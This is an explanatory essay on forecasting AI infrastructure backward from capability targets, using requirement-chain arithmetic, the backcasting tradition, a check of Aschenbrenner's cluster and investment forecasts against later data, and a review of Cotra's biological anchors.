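# Forecasting AI infrastructure backward from expected capabilities: how the method works and how it fails

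## What it means to forecast infrastructure from capability

Forecasting AI infrastructure from capability means starting with something an AI system might be able to do by a given date and working back to the computing power, chips, electricity and money it would need. Suppose an AI system could do a researcher's job in 2028. A forecaster would estimate the computation needed to create the system and to run it, then the number of chips needed to supply that computation, the electricity those chips would draw, and the total cost. These steps form a requirement chain. The ratios used to get from one step to the next, such as watts per chip or dollars per gigawatt, are called conversion coefficients.

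These forecasts matter most to people who have to commit money early. Chips, data centres and power plants are capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) and have a lead time, the delay between committing to capacity and being able to use it. A utility that waits for the automated researcher to appear before ordering turbines may be years late, but if it orders them early and the researcher never appears, it has to find another customer for the power. Planners in education, development aid, telecoms and electricity faced the same choice long before AI developers did, and some of them made expensive mistakes.

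### From a job to a number of power plants

"A researcher's job" is too vague to calculate with, so forecasters substitute a measurement. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Neither is the same as the job, and the wording of the target can move the date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND that language models drafted under human direction, cites a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median answer from 2023 was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of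 labour. The later date includes the time the economy takes to put the machines to work. This gap matters for infrastructure because a system that hardly anyone uses doesn't need many power plants.

Computation is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Total FLOP measures the size of a computation, and FLOP per second measures its speed. Training compute is the total FLOP used to create a model. Running compute, known in the literature as inference compute, is the computing power used to operate the model afterwards. Since a model can run for as long as anyone wants to use it, running compute is easiest to treat as a speed, in FLOP per second.

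Scaling laws connect training compute to performance. Researchers train a series of models of increasing size, measure how badly each one predicts text it has not seen, and find that the error falls along a smooth curve. A common form is

L = L₀ + k × C⁻ᵇ

where L is the prediction error, C the training compute, L₀ a floor that no amount of compute removes, and k and b constants that researchers fit to the data. The exponent b is small. With b = 0.05, for instance, ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes about a million times the compute. This is why forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The curve is about prediction error, though. At what error a model becomes able to do a researcher's job is a separate question, and the forecaster has to get the answer from somewhere else.

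Models also improve because researchers find better methods. Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which those methods cut the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If the factor is 3, a model that took 900 units of compute to train in 2024 takes 100 in 2026. Effective compute combines hardware and methods in one measure by multiplying physical training compute by the algorithmic progress accumulated since a base year. A forecaster can therefore state a requirement once, in effective compute, and divide it by accumulated progress to get the physical compute needed at any later date.

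The training half of the chain is then a product of factors:

cost = E × (1 / aᵗ) × 1 / (T × u × f) × w × m

Here E is the effective compute the capability requires, a is the yearly factor of algorithmic progress and t is the number of years since the base year, so E / aᵗ is the physical training compute. T is the length of the training run in seconds, f is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and u is the share of that peak the chip delivers in practice. Dividing the physical compute by T, f and u gives the number of chips. Multiplying that by watts per chip (w) gives power, and multiplying power by dollars per watt (m) gives the cost. Because chips differ, forecasters usually count in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance.

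For running the system, the number of copies (n) and the FLOP per second that each copy takes (r) replace the terms for training:

cost = n × r × 1 / (u × f) × w × m

The following example uses round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not as estimates. Suppose the automated researcher takes 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute in 2024 terms, and algorithmic progress is a factor of 3 a year. By 2028 methods have improved 81-fold, which leaves about 1.2 × 10²⁷ physical FLOP. An H100 peaks near 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at 40% of peak over a 100-day run it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the run takes roughly 360,000 chips. At 1 kilowatt each, they draw 0.36 gigawatts, about a third of the output of a large nuclear reactor. At $50 billion a gigawatt, that costs $18 billion. If algorithmic progress is a factor of 2 a year instead, and everything else stays the same, the run takes 1.8 million chips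 and 1.8 gigawatts, and costs $90 billion.

As for running, if one copy keeps one chip busy, a million copies take a gigawatt and ten thousand copies take a hundredth of that. The question about 2028 doesn't settle which. "Could do a researcher's job" fixes what one copy can do and leaves open how many copies anybody wants, so half of the chain cannot follow from the capability alone. (The two halves also overlap. A developer that has finished training can turn the same chips over to running copies, so the total lies somewhere between the larger half and the sum.)

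Multiplying uncertain factors multiplies their errors. The training chain has six factors up to its estimate of power. If each could be off by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the result is typically off by a factor of about 5.5. If the errors are all in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 64. In practice the errors are very unequal. An engineer can measure watts per chip, but nobody can measure the effective compute of a system that does not exist yet, and a careful figure for the chips does not make a guess about E more accurate.

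### Backward and forward

A lot of AI forecasting works forward, extending present inputs to estimate what capabilities they will produce. Sarma and colleagues describe compute-centric models, which project from trends in processing power, hardware investment and the compute that developers use for training. Backward forecasting starts with a capability and estimates the inputs it requires. Both methods can use the same equation relating inputs to capability. A forecaster who misjudges the link between compute and capability will misestimate the capability or its date when working forward, and the gigawatts required when working backward.

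Forecasting capability from investment and then investment from capability risks circular reasoning. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the inputs with real predictive value because investors are making informed bets with their own money, which seems right. But a forecaster who uses planned data-centre spending to conclude that the automated researcher will arrive in 2028, and then uses that arrival to conclude that the spending will happen, has assumed the spending they were trying to predict.

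Many forecasts combine a requirement chain with trend extrapolation. In "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster," from *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extended a trend in training compute to 2030 and converted the compute at each point into chips, power and dollars. He used the same conversions as a requirement chain, but took the amount of compute from the trend rather than from what a particular capability would need.

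### Plans, feasibility tests and predictions

The same chain of reasoning can serve as a plan, a feasibility test or a prediction. The arithmetic looks the same in each case, which is probably why people confuse them.

An organisation that wants the automated researcher can use the chain as a plan, listing what to build and subtracting lead times to work out when to order it. A plan asserts very little about the future, so it would not become a false forecast if the organisation lost interest next year.

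In a feasibility test, a forecaster argues that a capability will arrive after 2028 because the infrastructure it needs cannot exist by then. Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, ran a test of this general kind on the Danish region of Zealand, with the target of a wholly local, renewable energy supply by 2050. They projected that demand would grow from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 187 if nobody intervened, and they found only 129 petajoules of renewable resources, too little to meet the target. With the savings and efficiency measures they identified, demand falls to 75 petajoules and the target looks reachable, though losses in converting energy from one form to another make the comparison less exact than the totals suggest. The result therefore depended on the efficiency estimate, much as the result of the toy calculation above depended on algorithmic progress.

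A negative verdict also depends on how the forecaster defines "needs". In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimated that a large nuclear plant takes a decade to build and a combined-cycle gas plant about two years. A forecaster using those figures in 2024 would have ruled out 2028 if they allowed only new nuclear power, but not if they allowed gas. A positive verdict only removes one objection. Zealand's regional government had no significant formal authority over energy planning, as Damsø and colleagues point out, so municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have had to carry out the plan.

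To use the chain as a prediction is to argue that the capability is coming, so someone will build the infrastructure. Unlike a plan, this prediction assumes that the capability will arrive and that someone able to build the infrastructure will choose to. The choice is easy to overlook for training compute because predicting the capability already implies it. If the automated researcher cannot exist without a huge training cluster, then anyone who says it will exist in 2028 is also predicting that somebody will pay for the cluster before then. They therefore also need evidence about the payer, such as orders, contracts and revenue. The choice is easier to see for the compute used to run the system. Even if the system works well, its owner may run ten thousand copies instead of a million because there aren't enough customers.

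Aschenbrenner headed one passage "Will it be done? Can it be done?", and wrote that the electricity constraint "can, must, and will be solved". He supports "can" by counting gas wells and turbines, "must" by appealing to US national security, and "will" by citing purchases already under way and the rule that companies invest if they expect the returns to justify it. That rule depends on what returns companies expect, so a reader could accept every number about gas and still doubt that the spending will happen.

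### Where backward reasoning comes from

The Zealand study belongs to a tradition called backcasting, which is much older than AI forecasting and makes more modest claims. Its main predecessor is the distinction between exploratory and normative forecasting in Jantsch's *Technological forecasting in perspective*, published by the OECD in 1967. Exploratory forecasting works forward from the present, while normative forecasting begins with a goal. As Damsø and colleagues summarise him, Jantsch wanted planners to use normative forecasting to set aims for technological development, as in the Apollo programme. The US government had already chosen the Moon and was funding the programme, so there was no question of whether anyone would choose to build the rockets.

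In *Energy Strategy* (1976), the physicist Amory Lovins applied the approach to energy by comparing two fifty-year paths for the United States. One extrapolated the recent past. For the other, he started with long-term goals and what people want energy for, such as comfortable rooms, light and transport, then asked which sources would suit those uses. He also tested the official programme by listing what it would require. It would cost more than $1 trillion over 1976–85, and new plants alone would absorb about three quarters of the country's net private investment, compared with the quarter that energy had recently taken. He noted that changing one assumption, the expected growth of electricity use, from 6.5% to 5.5% a year would save about 18% of the investment.

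The Canadian researcher John Robinson gave the method its name in *Energy backcasting* (1982), which proposed setting policy goals and then working out how a country could meet them. Robinson's *Futures under glass* (1990), subtitled "A recipe for people who hate to predict", extended it to environment and development, over periods of 20 to 100 years. He wanted to know "how desirable futures can be attained", whether or not they were likely. *Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making* (Geurs and van Wee, 2004) sets out his procedure: define the purpose and scope, set measurable targets, describe the present system, specify outside variables such as economic growth, build the scenario, work out what people and institutions would have to do, and assess the impacts. If the numbers are inconsistent, the analyst revises the earlier steps. The aim is to find out whether the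 future is physically feasible and which policies would be needed to reach it.

Geurs and van Wee complain that Robinson's outline, like most backcasting studies up to then, pays too little attention to the path between now and the target year. Renewing a country's stock of vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft takes at least 15 to 30 years, so a fleet that is feasible in principle can still be impossible by the target year. An analyst looking a century ahead can perhaps treat lead times as a detail, but they are most of the problem for a system expected in 2028. Geurs and van Wee also point out that a government can adopt a target and miss it. Dutch policy called for no growth in carbon dioxide from road traffic between 1986 and 2000, but emissions from Dutch transport rose by about 30% in the 1990s alone.

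Later writers explicitly separated backcasting from prediction. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), in *Consolidating backcasting*, adopt a scheme that sorts scenarios by the question they are meant to address: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a specific target. Backcasting is for the last kind of question. Geurs and van Wee add that its value lies largely in turning up options that people had not considered, which a study can do even if the future it describes never comes about. An AI forecaster who reads a requirement chain as a prediction is making the sort of claim that Robinson designed his method to avoid. The claim may still be right, but backcasting provides no evidence for it.

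### What a prediction has to assume

To turn the arithmetic into a prediction, the forecaster has to assume that scaling continues. E describes a system larger or better than any that developers have trained, so the forecaster extends a curve from smaller models and assumes that models will keep getting better at the work as their prediction error falls. If that stops being true, there may be no finite E for the researcher's job, at least with current methods.

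The forecaster also has to assume that the efficiency gains are known. These gains compound, so a modest disagreement about one year's gain becomes a large one over four years, as the fivefold gap in the toy calculation shows. Better methods reduce the compute needed for each use of a model, but cheaper use can also lead people to use it more, which economists call the rebound effect. A forecaster who lowers r for efficiency but leaves n unchanged is assuming no rebound.

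The forecast also assumes that there will be demand. This assumption depends least on engineering, and the forecaster can infer almost nothing about it from E and a. Investors must pay for a training cluster before anyone knows whether the system will work, and customers must pay for the copies afterwards. If customers want a tenth of the copies that the forecaster assumed, nine tenths of the chips and power in the running half of the chain will have no buyer, however good the automated researcher is.

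## A full example: the trillion-dollar cluster

Aschenbrenner published Situational Awareness in June 2024, so we can now compare his forecasts with more than two years of events. "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster" presents two of those forecasts in tables. One is for the largest training cluster, meaning the largest group of chips that a developer uses together to train a model. The other is for annual global investment in AI.

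### Two trend lines

He starts the first table from GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022. Outside analysts thought OpenAI had used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. An H100 does the work of two or three A100s, so those chips were equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s. He then assumes that training compute keeps growing by half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) a year, so the cluster grows tenfold every two years.

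| Year | Largest cluster (H100-equivalents) | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

The power figures are the chip counts multiplied by 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Cost grows more slowly than the number of chips because he assumes that a dollar buys about 35% more compute each year. Without that improvement, a cluster with 10,000 times the compute of the 2022 one would cost $5 trillion. He calls these estimates back-of-the-envelope and says a trillion dollars might buy about three times the compute in the last row.

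For the second table, he estimates that AI investment in 2024 was already between $100 billion and $200 billion. Nvidia's data-centre sales were heading for about $100 billion a year, and close to half the cost of a data centre goes on things other than chips. He then doubles the total every year, which he calls his best guess. The last column compares the chips with the output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors.

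| Year | World AI investment | AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) | Their power, as a share of US electricity production | Their share of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | 400% |

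The largest cluster grows 3.2-fold a year while investment only doubles, so the cluster has to take a rising share of the total. Aschenbrenner expects this because he thinks the industry will consolidate around a few leading developers. The largest cluster holds 1–2% of a year's chips in 2024, and if the two growth rates last until 2030, it will hold between a sixth and a third. A reader could accept $8 trillion of annual investment and still doubt that anyone will put so much of it into one cluster.

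### Where the capability comes in

Both tables extend trends, so their figures don't depend on Aschenbrenner's opinion of what the 2030 cluster could do. He gives that opinion in a parenthesis after the first table. He thinks it "pretty likely" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, will need a cluster of about $100 billion or less. That is at most a tenth of the headline figure and falls between the 2026 and 2028 rows. A requirement chain for AGI would stop there. He suggests that developers might use the trillion-dollar cluster for superintelligence, meaning systems well beyond human ability, or for AGI if it turns out harder than he expects. He also thinks that having the most compute will still matter once AGI exists. These are possible reasons to want a trillion-dollar cluster, but none of them implies that particular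 size.

In his argument, the expected capability justifies the spending. So far, he argues, each tenfold increase in investment has produced enough revenue to justify it. OpenAI's revenue run rate (current revenue expressed as a yearly amount) reportedly went from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. He treats this as a doubling every six months and extends it to $10 billion by early 2025 and $100 billion by mid-2026. Along the way, he switches from OpenAI to a large technology company such as Google or Microsoft, for which $100 billion would be a big part of its business. To make that figure seem less strange, he points out that 350 million people pay for Microsoft Office. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, that would bring in about $140 billion a year.

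A trend drawn through two reports about one start-up is weak support for this, and he uses it mainly to reach $100 billion, after which his argument rests on AGI. He argues that the world's white-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so a system that did even a fraction of their work would pay for the trillion-dollar cluster. The rows for 2028 and 2030 therefore depend on capability after all, because somebody has to earn or borrow the money. In a footnote he concedes that companies may take a long time to fit weaker models into their work, and that revenue could lag until AI systems are as easy to take on as a new colleague.

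He also lists historical booms. Investment of $1 trillion a year by 2027 would be about 3% of US GDP, and British railway investment in the 1840s added up to around 40% of a year's GDP. This is decent evidence that a rich economy can spend on this scale.

### Clusters and spending against the forecast

An audit of the essay's numbers appeared in June 2025, when the largest cluster would have had about 300,000 H100-equivalents if it had followed the trend. The auditor could find no training run on more than 100,000 to 150,000 chips. Mark Zuckerberg had told investors that Meta was training its Llama 4 models on more than 100,000 H100s, and xAI had opened its Colossus site in Memphis with 100,000. The auditor concluded that the largest cluster was up to half an order of magnitude behind the trend.

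Epoch AI has since dated the first site with 300,000 H100-equivalents to 23 June 2025. The site is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs chips for the AI developer Anthropic. Both findings can be correct, because Epoch counts all the chips at a site and the audit covered only chips at work on one model. On Epoch's count, the forecast has done very well. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, which is almost exactly Aschenbrenner's rate. Epoch expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, also in Memphis, to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, when Aschenbrenner's forecast was a round million. In November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still listed it as the world's largest. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had found slower growth, with a doubling every nine months. At that pace, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents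 in mid-2024 would have grown to only about 635,000 two years later.

Power is on the line too. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives New Carlisle 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2 946 megawatts before cooling, where Aschenbrenner had 1 gigawatt. (About 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the order of the two sites is uncertain.)

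The next row, for 2028, looks harder to reach. He forecasts 10 gigawatts, but the largest site in Epoch's list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, is due to have 2.3 gigawatts when it is finished that year. The gap in chips is smaller. Epoch projects 3.7 million H100-equivalents for Meta's Hyperion site in January 2028, and if records kept doubling every seven months, a site would pass his forecast of 10 million that November. The gaps differ because newer chips do more computation per watt. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimated that 27 million H100-equivalents could run on 7.4 gigawatts. His compute forecast for 2028 could therefore come true even if his power forecast fails.

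Investment is ahead of the forecast. The doubling implied about $300 billion for 2025, and Reuters counted roughly $320 billion in planned capital expenditure at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The forecast for 2026 is $500 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the same four companies' plans at $720 billion to $740 billion, and *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports up to $828 billion for five technology companies. Some of that money goes on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but if AI accounts for a little over two thirds of the four companies' spending, they alone reach $500 billion. The forecast of $1 trillion for 2027 also looks attainable. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre owners could spend as much as $1.16 trillion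 that year.

The evidence on chips is less clear. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues cite an Epoch figure in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* of about 20 million AI chips in data centres in 2026, doubling every nine months. That implies about 12 million new chips in the previous year, at the low end of Aschenbrenner's "tens of millions". But many recent chips are more powerful than an H100. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the chips that Broadcom shipped for Google in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. If the 20 million are physical chips, shipments measured in H100-equivalents were probably well inside his range.

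Aschenbrenner's table implies a mid-teens share of TSMC's output for 2025, and whether that forecast was met depends on how the output is counted. The audit divided a Morgan Stanley estimate of 688,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) by a broad count of TSMC's advanced production and got 6–7%, yet it recorded the forecast as met. That verdict was right, but the audit's percentage doesn't support it. Aschenbrenner had counted about 400,000 leading-edge wafers a month, and 688,000 is 14% of a year's output at that rate.

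Total electricity use appears to be behind his forecast. The audit got close to his 2025 figure of 3% of US production only by including capacity that companies had contracted for but not yet received. He forecast 5% for 2026. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling, and such sites typically draw 60–80% of capacity. That comes to 12–16 gigawatts, or 2.5–3.4% of US production. Epoch leaves out many smaller data centres, so the true figure is higher by an unknown amount. A shortfall would count mildly against his power forecast but would be little evidence against his compute forecast, because chips have become much more efficient.

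### Revenue is late and training compute is hidden

The forecast of the first revenue milestone proved correct. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced in January 2025 that the company's AI business had reached a run rate of $13 billion, and Reuters reported a run rate of $10 billion for OpenAI that June.

*How did Leopold do?* (2026), a review in which Anthropic's model Claude did most of the analysis, put the best run rate at $60 billion in March, short of the milestone of $100 billion by mid-2026. One commenter thought this was not bad, since it was within a factor of two with months still to go. Another put Anthropic's revenue at only about $20 billion, so the observed revenue was also in dispute. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), which covers events up to 21 May, has Google still below $100 billion.

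Google may have got closer since then. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue was $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twice the level of a year earlier and equivalent to about $123 billion a year. But that figure includes ordinary storage and computing as well as rent from AI companies that use Google's chips. At least four fifths of it would have to come from AI for Google's AI revenue to reach $100 billion a year, and even then the rent might not count as the revenue from AI products that Aschenbrenner had in mind.

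Part of the delay comes from his arithmetic. Going from $10 billion to $100 billion takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months at his pace. A company with $10 billion in January 2025 would reach $100 billion in September 2026, and one starting from OpenAI's $2 billion in February 2024 would get there that December. This link seems late, but it would be premature to call it broken, since the growth rate he assumed never quite implied the date he gave.

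Training compute matters more for what the models can do, but it is much harder to observe. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The audit drew a trend line that started at GPT-4's release in March 2023 and rose half an order of magnitude a year. It placed xAI's Grok 3 about a third of an order of magnitude above the line. It placed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 about a quarter of an order of magnitude below the line, based on an admittedly speculative estimate. The available figure for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training, was 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a fifth of the trend value.

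As with the wafers, the result depends on the starting point. Aschenbrenner starts his trend line in August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which adds seven months of growth and nearly doubles the compute expected at any later date. Berg and Ho estimate that Grok 3, the largest training run known in July 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is almost exactly on this trend.

The same line reaches about 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. No public estimate exists for the closed models that the leading developers released in 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them is near it. The hardware for such a run exists, since 1.1 million H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak speed would perform about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. But Epoch cautions that a data centre's owner can divide it among users and run many jobs at once instead of using it all for one training run. Outsiders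 cannot learn how much of the computing went into any one model by counting the cooling units on the roof.

### Why the spending doesn't settle the argument about AGI

Reviewers broadly agree that Aschenbrenner's infrastructure forecasts have mostly held up. *How did Leopold do?* finds that investment is ahead of his predictions and that AGI by 2027 is unresolved, though it looked more credible in March 2026 than six months earlier. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* rates most of his technology and infrastructure forecasts favourably and most of his political ones, such as a government takeover of the leading AI companies, unfavourably. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), whose author estimates that AI wrote more than 30% of the text, rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Tallies like this are a poor guide to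 the essay's main claim because they count a forecast about capital expenditure and a forecast about AGI as one item each, and success on the first is very little evidence for the second.

People who disagree about AGI can expect the same spending. To show that his investment figures were not eccentric, Aschenbrenner cited a forecast by the chipmaker AMD of a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027. He took this to imply more than $700 billion of total AI spending, "pretty close to my numbers", and remarked that AMD surely believed in AGI much less than he did. That supports his investment forecast, but it also means that we could not use the investment to judge who was right about AGI.

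The spending is weak evidence that AGI is close, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. She also thinks spending on the scale of 2026 had an 80% chance if AGI is that close and a 60% chance if it isn't, because companies also build to serve present customers and because they fear falling behind competitors. Once she sees the spending, her estimate should rise from 20% to 25%. To reach 50%, she would have to believe such spending was four times as likely if AGI is close as if it isn't, and AMD's forecast is a reason to doubt that.

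Another reason is that AI investment can pay for search results, advertising or an office assistant instead of a very large training run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Some of the remaining 70–80% is still relevant to AGI, because it includes compute used by other developers of advanced models, such as Google.

The spending does remove the objection that nobody would pay for clusters large enough to test his view. On his cost figures, a $100 billion cluster is only a step or two beyond the sites now in operation. Whether it would be enough for AGI depends on how capability grows with training compute. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* recounts his argument, made elsewhere in the essay, that hardware and better methods would together raise effective compute by about five orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and 2027, bringing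 another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Checking this would require comparing the newest models' capabilities with their training compute, which developers have stopped publishing.

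## From a capability target to training compute

Forecasters usually estimate E, the effective compute that a capability requires, by fitting a curve to existing models' scores against their training compute, then finding the compute at which the curve reaches the target score.

### Reading the curve backwards

In the simplest version, the score rises by a fixed number of points each time compute grows tenfold:

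S = a + b × log₁₀(C)

Here S is the score, C is effective compute, b is the number of points that a tenfold increase adds, and a sets the height of the line. Solving for the E that gives a target score S* produces

E = 10^((S* − a) / b)

The formula is fragile because the slope b sits in an exponent. To see how fragile, start from the best existing model, which has a score of S₀. The number of orders of magnitude still to go is

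n = (S* − S₀) / b

If the true slope is 20% lower than the fitted one, n is 25% higher. The forecaster has then underestimated the compute requirement by a factor of about 3 for a target that seemed two orders of magnitude away, and by a factor of 10 for one that seemed four away. Errors later in the chain have smaller effects. A 20% error in watts per chip changes the power estimate by 20%, regardless of cluster size.

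This example uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, with assumed numbers throughout. The best model scores 165, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points, and an automated researcher would score 195. Closing that 30-point gap takes two tenfold increases, so the automated researcher would need 100 times the best model's effective compute. The table varies the number of points gained per tenfold increase and adds a more distant target.

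| Points per tenfold increase in compute | Compute needed for 195 | Compute needed for 225 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 320 times | 100,000 times |
| 15 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 20 | 32 times | 1,000 times |

If the middle estimate for 195 meant a $50 billion cluster, the other two would mean $16 billion and $160 billion. At 15 points per tenfold increase, raising the target from 195 to 205 multiplies the requirement by 4.6. All of this assumes that the line stays straight as far as the target.

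Often the forecaster doesn't know the training compute of recent models and has to estimate the slope b indirectly, by dividing the index's yearly rise by the yearly growth in effective compute. If the index rises 15 points a year while effective compute grows tenfold, b is 15, and a target 30 points away is two orders of magnitude and two years off. Suppose the forecaster then learns that methods improved more slowly than they thought, so effective compute grew by only half an order of magnitude a year. The slope doubles to 30 and the target is only one order of magnitude away, but reaching it still takes two years, and physical compute grows by the same amount in that time. A slope estimated this way therefore adds nothing to a trend line through the scores over time, unless growth in compute or progress in methods is about to speed up or slow down.

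### Biological Anchors

In 2020, the best language models were so far from doing a researcher's job that extrapolating their scores was little help. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy instead used biology to estimate the training compute required. Her target was transformative AI (TAI), meaning a single model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked when a developer could afford to train one.

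She began with the human brain, whose computing speed she put at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. For most of her estimates she assumed that a transformative model would need ten times that, because machine-learning designs still seemed cruder than the brain. She then calculated training compute as

training compute = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network, and K × Pᵅ is the number of training examples a network of that size needs. Cotra took α to be about 0.8, so the number of examples grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It may be about a second for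 predicting the next word, but could be months for learning to run a research project. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

Three of her anchors use this formula with short, medium and long horizons. A fourth also uses it, but gives the network only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The other two count computation directly instead of using the formula, one in a single person's brain up to age 32 and the other in all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. The medians below come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI. The weights come from Cotra because the summary switches the short-horizon and long-horizon weights.

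| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon (hours to days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon (months to years) | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, and the extremes rest on some very speculative assumptions. For the evolution estimate, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. The lifetime estimate starts from 32 years, or about a billion seconds, which at the brain's speed comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. She raised this by a factor of 1,000, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

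She also ruled out compute requirements that developers could already have met. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing StarCraft, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train, and she excluded anything below that, reasoning that somebody would already have built a transformative model if so little compute were enough. She also reduced the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions for higher requirements. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

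To turn requirements into dates, Cotra assumed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. After that, spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit. Her model gave a median date of 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and a probability of about 8% that the date would fall before 2030.

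### Why the date was too late

Few AI forecasters now expect transformative AI to take until the 2050s. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed Cotra's forecast in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and put current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He judged her close on spending and chip prices. Her assumptions for 2025, made five years earlier, multiply out to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is also Berg and Ho's estimate for Grok 3.

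Cotra's main error was her estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed a factor of about 1.3 a year, and Epoch AI later measured about 3.0. She had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on image recognition, which found that in 2019 a developer could match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, with 1/44 of the training compute. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, which is a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra chose a lower rate because researchers had been improving their scores on a narrow, well-defined test, and she expected less progress on a transformative task. Alexander cites later research in which the rate varied tenfold between tasks and was faster on harder ones, where researchers had more left to improve. So she adjusted in the wrong direction, though even 1.7 would have been far too low.

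Her medium-horizon anchor shows how much this mattered. The rows below all start from 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, include improvements in methods from 2020 onward, and leave out her limits on spending and on algorithmic progress.

| Yearly growth in physical compute | Yearly algorithmic progress | Requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (Cotra, after 2025) | 1.3 (Cotra) | 2044 |
| 3.6 (measured) | 1.3 (Cotra) | 2036 |
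| 1.9 (Cotra, after 2025) | 3.0 (measured) | 2032 |
| 3.6 (measured) | 3.0 (measured) | 2030 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone brings the date forward by twelve years. The last two rows hold only if her limits on total progress were also wrong. For the genome anchor, she allowed methods to improve by three orders of magnitude in total, which would take a little over six years at a factor of 3 a year.

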